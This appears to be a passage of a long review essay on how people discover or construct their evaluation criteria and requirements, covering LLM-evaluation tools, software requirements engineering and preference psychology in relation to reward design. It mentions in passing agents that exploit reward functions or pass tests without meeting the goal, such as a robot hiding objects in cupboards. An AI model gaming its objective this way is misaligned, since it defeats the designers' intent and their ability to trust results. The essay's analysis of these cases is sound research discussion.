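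Nine industry practitioners each tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The default task was to check a model's work on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model was supposed to list up to three well-known people, companies or other entities, describe each in one sentence, and not extract hashtags.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they only found out what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift and saw two kinds. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to suit what the model was doing.

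For example, two participants required the entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. This looks like a changed aim, since their original standard was clear.

The hashtags are a better example of an undecided case. The instruction not to extract hashtags had seemed clear enough until some outputs listed "#Nike" and others listed "Nike", taken from the same kind of hashtag. One participant noticed this and began to wonder whether a name was acceptable if the model removed the symbol, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another did not want Nike in the list at all, while a third wanted the name without the symbol.

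A new criterion is harder to classify. Someone who sees an unfamiliar kind of mistake and immediately rejects it did not foresee that case, but their standards may not have changed. Shankar and colleagues group such additions with reinterpretations, so the five participants whose criteria drifted may not have been undecided each time.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants adapted them to the particular outputs in front of them, and new outputs would keep arriving. They compare graders to judges, who can never foresee every case. But their study was too short to tell. The interface did not let people add criteria while they were grading, and only three of the nine participants either repeated the process or stopped because they were satisfied or tired. The researchers also recruited through a Twitter post for people interested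 in validating automatic evaluators, so the participants may have been unusually ready to question their own criteria.

### Criteria that fit the examples too well

Another possible explanation for criteria drift is that people may pick up criteria from whatever outputs they happen to see, then mistake them for their own standards. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, after a study that separated what people wrote before seeing outputs from what they wrote afterwards.

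The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had once sought help from a dietitian or tutor. Each person received three prompts, such as a request for advice on losing weight. For each prompt, they spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about 15 minutes reading three answers from different language models and revising the criteria. The researchers also had five language models write criteria in the same two stages.

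The experts set many criteria before they saw any answers. Dietitians, for example, specified limits on added sugar and acceptable calorie deficits. Afterwards, both experts and lay people added criteria in response to mistakes and omissions. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The dietitian probably already had an opinion on the paleo diet but had left it off the list.

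But participants also added criteria that described what the answers already did well. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, one dietitian wrote that an answer should state right away whether a product is ideal. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before they read the answers, but wrote 4.2 on average afterwards. Experts, lay people and language models all began to write criteria about features they saw in the answers, so their lists became more alike.

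Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much resembles overfitting, where a machine-learning model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs, much as software teams gather requirements before they build. One EvalGen participant had suggested the opposite, that the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

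In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) found some support for the worry about overfitting. They observed 15 practitioners at IBM refining criteria over 131 evaluations. When participants scored outputs one at a time, their most common change (37 percent) was to make a definition more specific. One participant first required an email about an office Christmas party to be inclusive, then specified that it should use words such as "holiday" and "festive". That works for a party invitation, but would be an odd way to judge whether an email about parental leave was inclusive. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest showing people a variety of tasks so that their criteria do not become too narrow.

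The staged study cannot show how much people overfit, because everyone who received a given prompt saw the same three answers. A dietitian asked about diet will naturally think of nutrition first, and may have cared about clear writing all along. A better experiment would show two groups different answers and then have both grade the same third set. The grades should be alike if the earlier answers only reminded people of standards they already held, and should differ if people took their standards from those answers.

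Such an experiment would also have to allow for people grading the same thing differently on different days. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart, and included one identical idea both times without telling them. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

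Zhang and colleagues describe this as drift in the researchers' standards. But the average rating rose by only 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant, and the importance that people gave to originality, clarity and other criteria did not change significantly either. Ordinary inconsistency explains these results at least as well as drift does. A person who reverses a grade in EvalGen may likewise still want the same thing as before.

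### Attune and the order of discovery

Shankar also helped design Attune, a newer tool for scoring large collections of texts, such as student essays or patient records (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Keeping Score?*). Attune reverses the usual order of work by comparing texts before it sets criteria. The user describes the task but need not supply criteria. A language model compares about a quarter of all possible pairs of texts and gives reasons for each preference. Attune merges the reasons into a list of criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. The user can then edit the criteria or drag a text to a different score, which Attune keeps fixed when it recalculates the rest.

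Before building Attune, the researchers watched 12 practitioners refine scores with a simpler chat tool. Like the people who used EvalGen, these participants discovered their criteria gradually. One wondered whether the list of criteria would ever be complete.

Eight specialists in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then tried Attune itself, and they behaved differently. They looked over the criteria early on. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. An emergency surgeon, for instance, added age to the criteria for ranking injured patients, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. After that first check, the specialists rarely went back to the list.

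This suggests that criteria may drift less when people can see at the start what varies across a whole collection. It could equally mean that the participants deferred to a list that looked complete. Some added a criterion, found that no text met it, and were reassured that Attune had missed nothing. But Attune can only find criteria that the texts in the collection display, so its list may fit those texts very well and fail on new ones. Participants spent 35 to 40 minutes with one collection, and none came back later with new texts.

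Participants spent most of their remaining time on how to combine the criteria into a score. The surgeon explained that altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than after a physical injury. A teaching assistant wanted to add points for some features of an essay and subtract points for others, and found Attune's rules unnatural because they required several conditions to hold at once. Sony AI's engineers had faced a similar problem when they chose the size of GT Sophy's collision penalties.

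### Undecided, or unable to say?

A person who can't express a standard may still be able to apply it. One of the 12 practitioners who used the simpler chat tool struggled to describe a change to the scoring, saying, "I don't know how to phrase this." Attune lets people drag a text to the score they think it deserves, and a teaching assistant used this to put the best essay at 9, near the top of the scale. Someone who can do that confidently has decided how good the essay is, even if they would have trouble writing the rule.

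*DuetUI* (2025), a study of people building software interfaces with an AI agent, reports that users could describe the outcome they wanted but struggled to break it into parts that a machine could carry out. The mathematicians who rewrote their scores for AlphaEvolve often had the same difficulty.

People may also fail to list a criterion they would recognise at once. Eight of the nine EvalGen participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one of them mentioned getting writer's block when thinking up checks. Recognising a criterion is good but not conclusive evidence that the person already held it, because people can also persuade themselves that a plausible suggestion is what they wanted.

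People who are undecided about what they want show it in their verdicts on outputs. If someone rewords a criterion but still sorts the same outputs into good and bad, they were having trouble expressing what they wanted. If they hesitate over an output, or reverse their verdict for a reason they can give, their standard was probably unsettled. Several EvalGen participants went back and changed their grades. But stable grades can also mislead. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

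A group can be undecided even when each of its members knows what they want. When the IBM participants judged whether the party email was inclusive, some wanted it to mention Christmas, Hanukkah, Kwanzaa and Diwali, while others wanted it not to mention any culture. Each participant may have held a firm view from the beginning, but a company that employed them all would still have to choose between these views.

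None of these studies counted how often people were undecided and how often they merely struggled to express themselves, and some research assumes that people start out undecided. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) presents a language model designed to help people discover what they want. In a test with 75 people on writing tasks, 84 percent of those who used it rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for an ordinary model. The test assumed that users begin without fully formed intents, and slightly higher ratings cannot confirm that assumption. Psychologists who believe that people construct many preferences only when asked for them would find it plausible, but would also warn that the questions can shape the answers.

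Researchers could measure indecision by collecting people's verdicts on a fixed set of outputs before and after those people revise their criteria. They would also need to have people judge some outputs twice without revising their criteria in between, as Zhang and colleagues did with their research idea, to find out how much the verdicts vary anyway.

### Poor outputs are not exploits

Among these participants, only the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve dealt with real exploits. AlphaEvolve searched for high scores under the evaluation functions the mathematicians had written, and when they revised a function, it searched again under the new one. The models in the EvalGen and staged studies had answered prompts, but no one had trained them or selected their answers to satisfy the participants' criteria. The texts in Attune were existing essays, contracts and records. The participants in these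 studies saw ordinary mistakes, or scores they disagreed with.

Optimizing a model against a set of criteria exposes flaws in the criteria that the model's ordinary mistakes may not. Suppose a developer relaxes the rule about proper nouns so that only most of the entities must satisfy it. With the outputs from the EvalGen study, this lets through a few harmless exceptions. But a system trained against the relaxed rule could learn to give two proper nouns and one piece of rubbish every time, and the developer might regret the change. So the criteria people settle on after looking at ordinary outputs may fail under optimization, and people may learn something different about their standards from an exploit.

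The published exploits from AlphaEvolve do not show people working out what they want after seeing results, because a mathematician doesn't need to deliberate before rejecting a list that misreports its length. The clearest signs of indecision come from people grading ordinary outputs. GT Sophy's collision penalties are still a better example of exploits and indecision occurring together than anything in these studies.

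## What has requirements engineering learned about late requirements?

Long before anyone trained an agent on a reward function, software engineers were building what clients had asked for and then hearing that the clients wanted something else. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be, and requirements engineering is the work of collecting these statements and keeping them up to date. A late requirement is one that comes up after building has started. *Requirements change*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, treats late requirements as normal in large systems, partly because the people who want a system keep revising their understanding of the problem while others build it.

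Some late requirements have nothing to do with what the client knew. Daniel Berry (2004), in *The Inevitable Pain of Software Development*, cites figures from Bennett Lientz and Burton Swanson on maintenance, the work programmers do on software already in use. They attribute 20 percent of maintenance to correcting errors and 80 percent to changing requirements. Of those changes, 31 percent adapted the software to new platforms, or about a quarter of all maintenance. A client can need this kind of change after buying a new kind of computer, without having learned anything about what they want. The other changes improved performance or added functions. The client may have known they wanted these all along, never thought about them, or had no view until the software was running.

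### Matching couples for a dance

In 1966 Berry wrote a program to pair up boys and girls for a synagogue youth group's dance. Everybody filled in a questionnaire twice, once about themselves and once about their ideal partner. The program took each person in turn and looked for the best match. While coding, Berry realised that a match had to suit both people, and then that the program had to skip anyone already paired. The worse problem, which he saw next, was that someone's ideal partner might already be paired with a person who suited that partner less, and the last few people might be left with very bad matches.

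He decided to match the hardest cases first, which were the tallest girls and the shortest boys, because a girl taller than her partner counted as a disaster at the time. Each discovery meant throwing away code.

Berry would surely have agreed, before writing any code, that a match should suit both people. The order of matching, however, looks like an undecided case. Giving the tall girls first pick can leave somebody else with a worse partner, and nothing in the questionnaire settles how much worse is fair. Berry found this problem by working through what his own program would do, before any couple had met.

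### Why building changes the specification

*On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives two arguments against completing a specification before implementation begins, a practice some computer scientists recommended around 1980. First, the available technology may force a change to the specification. If a programmer stores a list in a fixed-size block of memory, the list acquires a maximum length that the specification never mentioned. Second, the implementation may suggest additions. A programmer who builds a text editor's search command on an existing pattern-matching routine may find that the routine also handles wild cards, and decide to offer them to users.

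Their extended example is the controller for a package router, a machine that sorts packages by letting them slide down branching pipes into bins. Each fork has a two-way switch with sensors around it. The natural specification is that every package should reach the bin marked on it. But packages slide at different speeds, and two with different destinations may arrive so close together that the controller has no time to move the switch between them, so one will go to the wrong bin. Somebody then has to decide whether it matters which wrong bin it goes to, whether the machine should protect the packages behind it, and whether to alert an operator.

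The client still wants every package to reach its bin. But the client had no view on which failures were tolerable, and nobody had reason to form one before the builders chose pipes and gravity. This is close to Hart's account of the toy car in the park, where ignorance of fact left the aim indeterminate, except that here the new facts came from the builders' choice of machine.

### One second or four?

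*Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes users who can't specify a screen layout in advance but say, "I'll know it when I see it". Boehm considers this so common with new interactive systems that their requirements generally can't be known before implementation. He recommends developing prototypes, requirements and design together in repeated rounds, tackling the biggest risks first.

The users' promise, taken literally, suggests that they already have a standard but can't put it into words, so a case from the early 1980s is better evidence that people hadn't decided. A large government organisation hired TRW to build an information system for more than a thousand users. The two parties wrote a response time of under one second into the contract, relying largely on surveys of those users and a simplified performance analysis. The requirements had run to two thousand pages before the architects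 discovered that only a highly customised design could be that fast. The design needed more than 25 powerful minicomputers to predict what each user would request next and keep copies of the data ready, and its estimated cost was nearly $100 million.

The customer and TRW then built a prototype of the user interface. It showed that a four-second response would satisfy users 90 percent of the time, and a much simpler design could deliver that for $30 million.

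The users presumably meant what they told the survey, since a faster system is nicer to use. But they had not chosen between one second and four knowing what each would cost, and Boehm notes that the one-second figure fitted the users' expectations but not the customer's budget. A team that delivered the $100 million system would have met the contract exactly. As with GT Sophy's collision penalty, the hard part was choosing a number that traded one good thing against another.

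This is one story, from an engineer explaining the method he invented. He also lists conditions under which a project can safely finish its requirements first, including that the requirements are knowable, will not change much and suit everyone with a stake in the system. If all the conditions hold, he thinks the risk lies in failing to specify the requirements.

### Requirements with no client behind them

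A stronger claim, that developers make requirements up, comes from *A review of the state of the practice in requirements modeling* (Lubars, Potts and Richter, 1993), a survey of 23 software projects. Ward (1994), in *Language Oriented Programming*, summarises its first finding as "Requirements were invented, not elicited." *An analysis of empirical requirements engineering survey data* (Paech, Koenig and colleagues, 2005) lists a 1992 study based on interviews with 87 staff at ten companies, which is probably the same survey.

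The slogan could mislead, because about two-thirds of the projects had a potential market but no customer, so there was nobody to elicit requirements from. The developers' "requirements" were preferences, which they ranked so that they could drop the lowest ones if the schedule slipped. Potts, who co-wrote the survey, returned to the subject in *Invented requirements and imagined customers* (1995), on off-the-shelf software. A developer who invents a requirement for strangers is guessing what they already want, and may be wrong. The survey's other findings are more informative about real clients. Clients were rarely able to give a complete specification at any stage, and requirements for user interfaces changed continually.

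In *The illusion of requirements in software development*, Ralph (2013) goes further and suggests that many projects may have no useful requirements at all. His example is an organisation whose office workers are burning out. It could buy them better software or hire more people. The analyst can state a goal, such as shorter working hours, but anything more specific depends on which solution the organisation picks. Unless somebody has explored every possible solution, there may be another that has nothing in common with the known ones.

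The argument becomes clearer with a little set notation. Write F(s) for the set of features that a solution s has. If a requirement is a feature that every acceptable solution shares, then the requirements for a goal are

R = F(s₁) ∩ F(s₂) ∩ … ∩ F(sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are all the acceptable solutions. Each newly discovered solution adds another set to the intersection, so R can shrink but never grow. An analyst who knows one solution will take all its features for requirements.

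The package router is a fair test of Ralph's claim. A warehouse could sort packages with pipes and switches, conveyor belts and mechanical arms, or people pushing trolleys. A rule about when to move a switch applies only to the pipes, and a rule about rest breaks applies only to the people, so Ralph is right about those rules. But all three methods have to get packages into the correct bins without crushing them, and fast enough to keep up with deliveries. A warehouse manager would find these conditions useful, though they are few and rather general.

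As people find more solutions, the true list of shared features can only get shorter, while the list of written conditions gets longer. Suppose an engineer proposes firing packages through the air into their bins. The manager will object to the danger to staff, but may never have written down that sorting should be safe to stand next to, because every method anyone had considered was safe enough. The fusion agent revealed an unwritten condition of this kind when it used the wrong coils.

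Ralph also warns that analysts who have few real requirements may pass off design decisions as requirements. Designers do much the same when they reward a self-driving car for keeping to the centre of its lane, because they turn one way of driving safely into part of the goal.

### "Shall" and "might"

In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*, Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph (2019) report two controlled experiments on whether it would matter if engineers used a weaker word than "requirement". They drew up 25 wishes for a health and fitness app and gave them to postgraduate students with at least a year's experience of software development. Everyone received the same wishes in a list and had an hour to design the app on paper.

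In the first experiment, 42 students in Britain were randomly assigned to read either a list of "requirements", with items such as "The system shall measure calorie intake", or a list of "ideas", in which the system "might" do so. In the second experiment, with 34 students in Finland, the researchers compared ideas with requirements sorted into five levels of priority. Two judges then scored each anonymous design from 1 to 5 for originality and practicality.

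| Experiment | Wording | Mean originality | Mean practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ideas | 3.43 | 2.52 |
| First | Requirements | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Second | Ideas | 3.06 | 1.94 |
| Second | Prioritised requirements | 2.06 | 3.12 |

All four differences were statistically significant and large for such a small change in wording, though with so few participants their exact sizes are uncertain. If one design is picked at random from each group in the first experiment, the chance that the "ideas" design is the more original is 49 percentage points higher than the chance that it is the less original (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 74).

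Mohanani and colleagues suspect that the word "requirement" makes designers fixate on the list instead of exploring. Their evidence is mixed. Students who read "shall" did rate the list as more important. The researchers had expected this rating to explain why the students' designs were less original, but it helped to explain only why they were more practical. The results also call for caution because the participants were students, the stakes were low, and the paper's first author was one of the judges in the first experiment.

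The experiments also involved no client, so they can't show whether the wishes were real. They do show that confident wording discourages people from questioning a wish, which matters if the client was unsure of it. Mohanani and colleagues believe that clients often are unsure, and that an analyst and a user create passing preferences together during an interview, which the analyst then writes down as if they were firm. They suggest that engineers could record how sure they are of each item, for instance that they are 80 percent certain the system will need encryption.

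An ordinary reward function has no equivalent of "might". A designer can give a doubtful term a small weight, but a small weight normally means that the goal matters little. The agent will pursue a doubtful term exactly as it pursues one of the same weight that the designer is sure about.

### The case for settling requirements early

Not everyone was persuaded that requirements should be left to emerge. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, argues that extra effort does the most good at the start of a project, and that most projects that are cancelled or fail began to fail at that stage. He accepts the complaint that customers don't know what they want and keep changing their minds, but sees it as a reason for stronger management, with set procedures and deadlines for changes and, if necessary, early cancellation. Above all, he says, managers should stop programmers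 from starting too soon, because the code they write will burden the project from then on.

Hoare also warned that programmers under time pressure may adapt a program to pass its tests rather than to meet the rest of its specification, a danger that anyone who trains coding agents would recognise. He advised planning many more tests than there would be time to run, generating them as directly as possible from the specification, and choosing among them at random at the last minute. This makes it harder to aim at particular tests, but it can't help with anything the specification leaves out.

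Daniel Berry, who had compared programming to skiing ahead of an avalanche of new requirements, later argued for finding many of them early. In *Scope Determined (D) Versus Scope Determining (G) Requirements*, Berry, Lucena and colleagues write that adding a requirement to finished software costs at least ten times as much as including it from the start. They cite a textbook and a 1981 book by Boehm, whose story about response times supports the opposite view. They concede that some studies favor early specification and others favor gradual specification.

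Their explanation is that the two camps have different requirements in mind. Take a calculator that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides. Adding exponents would make it a different calculator, and clients never stop asking for such additions. A check for division by zero is different, because division doesn't work properly without it. Anyone who asks for division has implicitly asked for the check, and an analyst could find it by thinking hard enough about what division needs. Berry and colleagues want developers to work out everything the chosen features imply before coding them, and to leave new features for a later version.

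Many exploits, like the one with the StarCraft shields, involve a requirement that the stated goal already implied, as do Cognition's "thoroughness" criteria for coding agents. But an implied requirement can still leave something to decide. The calculator has to handle division by zero, and the designer has to choose whether it shows an error message, an infinity sign or nothing at all. The ramming question is harder still to classify, because any idea of a proper race implies some rule about contact but not how strict the rule should be.

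Their evidence comes from earlier case studies, most of which Berry had supervised or co-written, and they classified the requirements afterwards. In one, a company had to rebuild a product on a new platform, and the project manager's entire specification was "Mimic this Webpage." The programmers started coding right away and delivered after 24 months, six months late. Testers logged 681 problems in the next three months. Daniel Isaacs, one of the developers, examined the first 100 and attributed 37 to missing requirements and 63 to programming mistakes. In principle, the team could have found every missing requirement on the old web page. What the product should do was already settled, and the team would have gained a lot by studying the page before coding.

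### A second time through

The most successful case was a master's project by Lihua Ou, who built a program for drawing pictures. Her supervisor, Berry, was also her customer. He made her write the user's manual first and sent it back whenever he disliked something or couldn't follow it. She had planned two months for the manual, but it took nearly five months and eleven versions. Design, coding and testing then took about four months instead of the planned seven, and she finished on schedule. Three later revisions of the manual dealt with minor problems, such as poor responses to input errors, and took her only a few hours.

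The early specification worked, which supports settling requirements early. But Berry, the customer, already had very clear ideas about what he wanted because he had used prototypes of the program that earlier students had built.

Nearly twenty years earlier, Berry and Wing (1984) had proposed an explanation that fits this case in *Specifying and Prototyping*. They noticed that some successful teams wrote a formal specification before the software, while others wrote a prototype first. In both methods, the final program is a second pass through the problem, and they wondered whether this mattered more than anything particular to either method. According to *History of Iterative and Incremental Development*, Winston Royce had given similar advice in 1970, saying that the customer should receive the second version of a new kind of program.

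The first pass only counts, in their view, if a machine checks it. A person writing an informal description can skip an awkward part of the problem without noticing, which is harder to do when the work has to pass a compiler or theorem prover, or run as a program. When Berry wrote his matchmaking program, for example, he had to tell the computer what to do with the last few couples.

Berry and Wing offer all this as conjecture. They discuss an experiment in which groups of students built the same product, either by prototyping or from a specification. The students who prototyped produced a smaller product with less effort, and it performed about as well and was easier to use. But they planned less and had more trouble fitting the parts together. Berry and Wing point out that the experiment doesn't test their idea, because the specifications were not necessarily formal and the prototypers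 never built a second version.

The reviews for FrontierCode 2.0 provide similar evidence, since a second look often revealed faults in code that projects had already accepted.

### From prototypes to trained agents

Prototyping is now routine. *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018), a survey of 228 organisations in ten countries, found it among the most used ways of eliciting requirements, along with interviews and facilitated meetings. A half-trained agent can serve as a prototype in one respect, because a training run tests the objective automatically and rigorously. A designer who has watched a run go wrong can write the next version of the objective with the difficult cases in mind.

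But a prototype is a builder's best guess at what the client wants. Builders fill gaps in the specification using common sense and some knowledge of the client, though they may lean towards what is convenient for them. At one company that Berry and colleagues studied, managers ended requirements work on the scheduled date whether or not it was finished, and programmers made up the missing details based on what they thought was needed and often on what made their own jobs easier. They were still trying to build the product. An agent in training fills the gaps with whatever earns the most reward, and the more thoroughly it searches, the less likely the result is to resemble anything a builder would have proposed.

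Designers therefore tend to learn different things from prototypes and exploits. A competent prototype is usually close to what the client would accept, so the client's reaction concerns fine differences that take some thought, such as whether four seconds is too long to wait. Exploits are often so far from the goal that nobody needs to think about them, which may be partly why so many of the designers who found exploits in games and simulations rejected them outright. This also suggests that exploits could become more informative about intent as objectives improve. GT Sophy's early versions were plainly too rough or too timid, and the agent started to drive in ways that a steward might argue about only when the penalties were about right.

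The tenfold cost of a late requirement does not carry over so simply either, because it reflects how much finished code has to change. Peter Whidden only had to change one number and retrain his Pokémon agent, and the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve restarted their runs freely. When runs are that easy to repeat, a designer loses little by discovering a requirement late. The old argument for thinking first applies again when a training run is expensive or the agent is operating a real reactor.

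Another advantage of ordinary software projects is that a programmer can notice a gap in the requirements document and ask the client about it. A reward function, by contrast, assigns a number to everything the agent does, including things the designer never considered. If the designer has no view on ramming and leaves it out, the agent learns that ramming carries no penalty.

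## Is intent discovered, made or changed?

When a designer leaves ramming out of a reward function, they may already have a view on whether it is acceptable, or they may have none. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people hold such views before anyone asks. Four of their positions lead to different expectations about what happens when a designer encounters an exploit.

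To compare these views, suppose a designer wants a robot to keep a flat tidy, and gives it more reward the fewer loose objects a camera can see at the end of each day. The robot learns to put everything in the cupboards. One evening the designer opens a cupboard and finds half a sandwich and a half-finished jigsaw puzzle, which the robot has slid onto a tray without disturbing a piece and will bring back on request.

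The sandwich is an unforeseen case, since hardly anyone wants food rotting in a cupboard. The jigsaw is harder to classify, because the table is clear, the puzzle is intact, and the designer doesn't know whether to object.

### Complete preferences and too little time

The designer may have a preference about the jigsaw but not have worked it out yet. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this assumption. To define how badly an AI system with the wrong objective can do, it needs a true reward function to measure the damage against.

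Marklund and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a designer might be uncertain. Empirical uncertainty comes from not knowing the facts, such as how the robot's gripper behaves. Specification uncertainty comes from not having put in the time and effort to write something out as a program. Designers can be uncertain about the environment for both reasons. But Marklund and colleagues assume that designers are uncertain about their own preferences only because they lack time, and could in principle specify them if they had enough. Someone who knows how to do long division is uncertain in much the same way about the answer to a problem they haven't started.

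This assumes a great deal about the designer. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out when a reward function can express a goal exactly. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of what an agent observes and does, and of gambles between histories. The ranking has to satisfy five conditions, and one of them is completeness. For any two options A and B:

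A ≿ B or B ≿ A

The symbol ≿ means "is at least as good as". If A ≿ B and B ≿ A, the designer is indifferent between A and B. Bowling and colleagues point out that indifference differs from having no preference. Someone equally happy with an apple or a banana has compared them, but may be unable to compare justice with mercy. If the designer can't compare a clear table with the puzzle put away to a cluttered table with the puzzle out, their preferences violate completeness, and no reward function represents the goal exactly.

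The assumption is more plausible than it may sound. The designer's hesitation over the jigsaw doesn't refute it, since the designer may only have needed time to reach the answer, and people do settle a great many odd cases once they think about them. If it is correct, the designer would have reached the same verdict a year earlier, given a good description of the cupboard and long enough to think. The exploit would then show only where the written reward departs from what the designer already wanted, and the cases that looked undecided would be ones the designer hadn't finished thinking through.

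The phrase "given sufficient time" sets no limit, so a defender can explain any change of mind by saying that the designer hadn't finished thinking. A year of thought might also change what the designer wants, and two people who began with the same preferences might finish the year with different ones.

### Preferences that people discover through experience

The economist Charles Plott set out the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott held that each person has coherent preferences but does not necessarily act on them at first. People make biased choices when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough experience and a good enough incentive, they arrive at "considered choices" that reflect stable underlying preferences.

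The designer would then have to live with the robot to find out how they feel about it putting the jigsaw away. In the first week, they might enjoy the clear table. By the fourth, they would have given up on the puzzle because asking for it back is a nuisance, and they would object to the robot putting away anything unfinished. A designer with the same tastes who started with a different robot would eventually object to this too.

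Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, discuss how this idea defends standard economic theory. It treats inconsistent answers in experiments as errors in what people state, so their actual preferences may still be consistent. Braga and Starmer also separate learning how an institution works from "value learning", or learning about one's own tastes. The robot's designer does both, learning about the reward function by noticing that the camera can't see into cupboards and about their own tastes by finding out how much they hate sending for things.

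Discovery can also stop too early. According to *Preference Discovery*, a theoretical study, people's choices may settle into a stable ranking that differs from their underlying preferences, and the mistake can last a lifetime. This is most likely with things people expect to dislike or seldom encounter. For example, a designer who is disgusted by the sandwich and locks every cupboard will never learn whether they would have liked having the puzzle put away.

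### Preferences that people construct when asked

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic (1995) retells a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire best, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. People have no master list of preferences to consult in such cases, so they form a preference on the spot.

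Much of the evidence concerns gambles. In one experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents. A typical pair was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 to win 12 chips | 1 in 12 to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 to win 79 chips | 10 in 12 to lose 5 chips |

Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and people chose the two about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They put the higher price on the long shot about 88 percent of the time, and 87 percent of the people who had chosen the safer bet did the same. Slovic suggests that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards imprecisely, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

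Economists tried to get rid of these preference reversals. In 1979, Plott and David Grether ran experiments that they said were designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They added special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers later eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

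That success supports Plott's later hypothesis, though people may also learn from harsh penalties to be consistent without revealing what they like. Sugden and several colleagues found in their own tests that people often kept departing from standard theory even after repeated, paid experience.

Another finding that Slovic reviews is directly relevant to reward functions. Researchers asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67 percent chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4 percent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People give more weight to the most important consideration when they choose than when they set a figure to balance two options.

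Designers choose when they watch two recordings and say which is better, and they set balancing figures when they decide the size of a penalty. The robot's designer might prefer a run that leaves the puzzle out, then pick weights under which the robot puts it away. Sony AI's engineers may have faced the same difficulty when they set GT Sophy's collision penalties.

If preferences are constructed, the designer's verdict on the jigsaw will depend on the circumstances. The designer may approve after seeing a photograph of the clear table beside one of yesterday's mess, but be annoyed after coming home eager to finish the puzzle. An exploit is a vivid cue, and Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest in a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, that people may use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

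Some verdicts can still be better than others. Slovic quotes an earlier paper he wrote with Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory about surveys that ask people to put a price on clean air or wetlands. They recommended that survey designers work as architects who build "a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. A designer who has compared several ways of tidying, for several purposes, has a better claim to a defensible verdict than one who reacts to a single photograph.

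### Making a vague aim specific

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and a contractor spent around half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system that would take each passenger to their destination without stops or changes. Millgram (2008) uses it in *Specificationism* to explain a kind of reasoning that philosophers had neglected. A commuter stuck in traffic might well say that someone should build it, but the goal was still too vague for anyone to ask a supplier to bid for a part. People first had to finish deciding what they wanted built.

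Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what is "toward the end", and many readers took him to mean that people reason only about means. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two things the phrase can cover. One is a means to a settled goal that can be described without mentioning the means, as a drug is a means to relieving pain. The other is something that counts in itself as part of achieving the end. Working out what would count is also deliberation, and Wiggins credits Aristotle with treating it as an intellectual problem. Aurel Kolnai had gone further in 1962, according to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, and held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

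When a designer asks a robot to keep a flat tidy, the word "tidy" clearly rules out a floor covered in rubbish, but it leaves open whether an unfinished puzzle belongs on the table. To decide, the designer can ask why they wanted a tidy flat. If they wanted to impress guests, the robot may as well put the puzzle away. If they wanted the rooms to be pleasant to use, it should leave things that are in use where they are.

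Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents specifying an aim as an alternative both to applying a rule and to finding means. He had given a stricter definition in a 1990 article. Roughly, a new aim specifies an old one if everything that satisfies the new aim would also satisfy the old one, and the new aim adds relevant detail, such as how, when or why. This helps to distinguish settling an undecided case from changing the aim. "Tidy, with things in use left out" specifies "tidy". A designer who decides to accept some rubbish on the floor has changed the aim, as two EvalGen participants did when they relaxed their rule about proper nouns.

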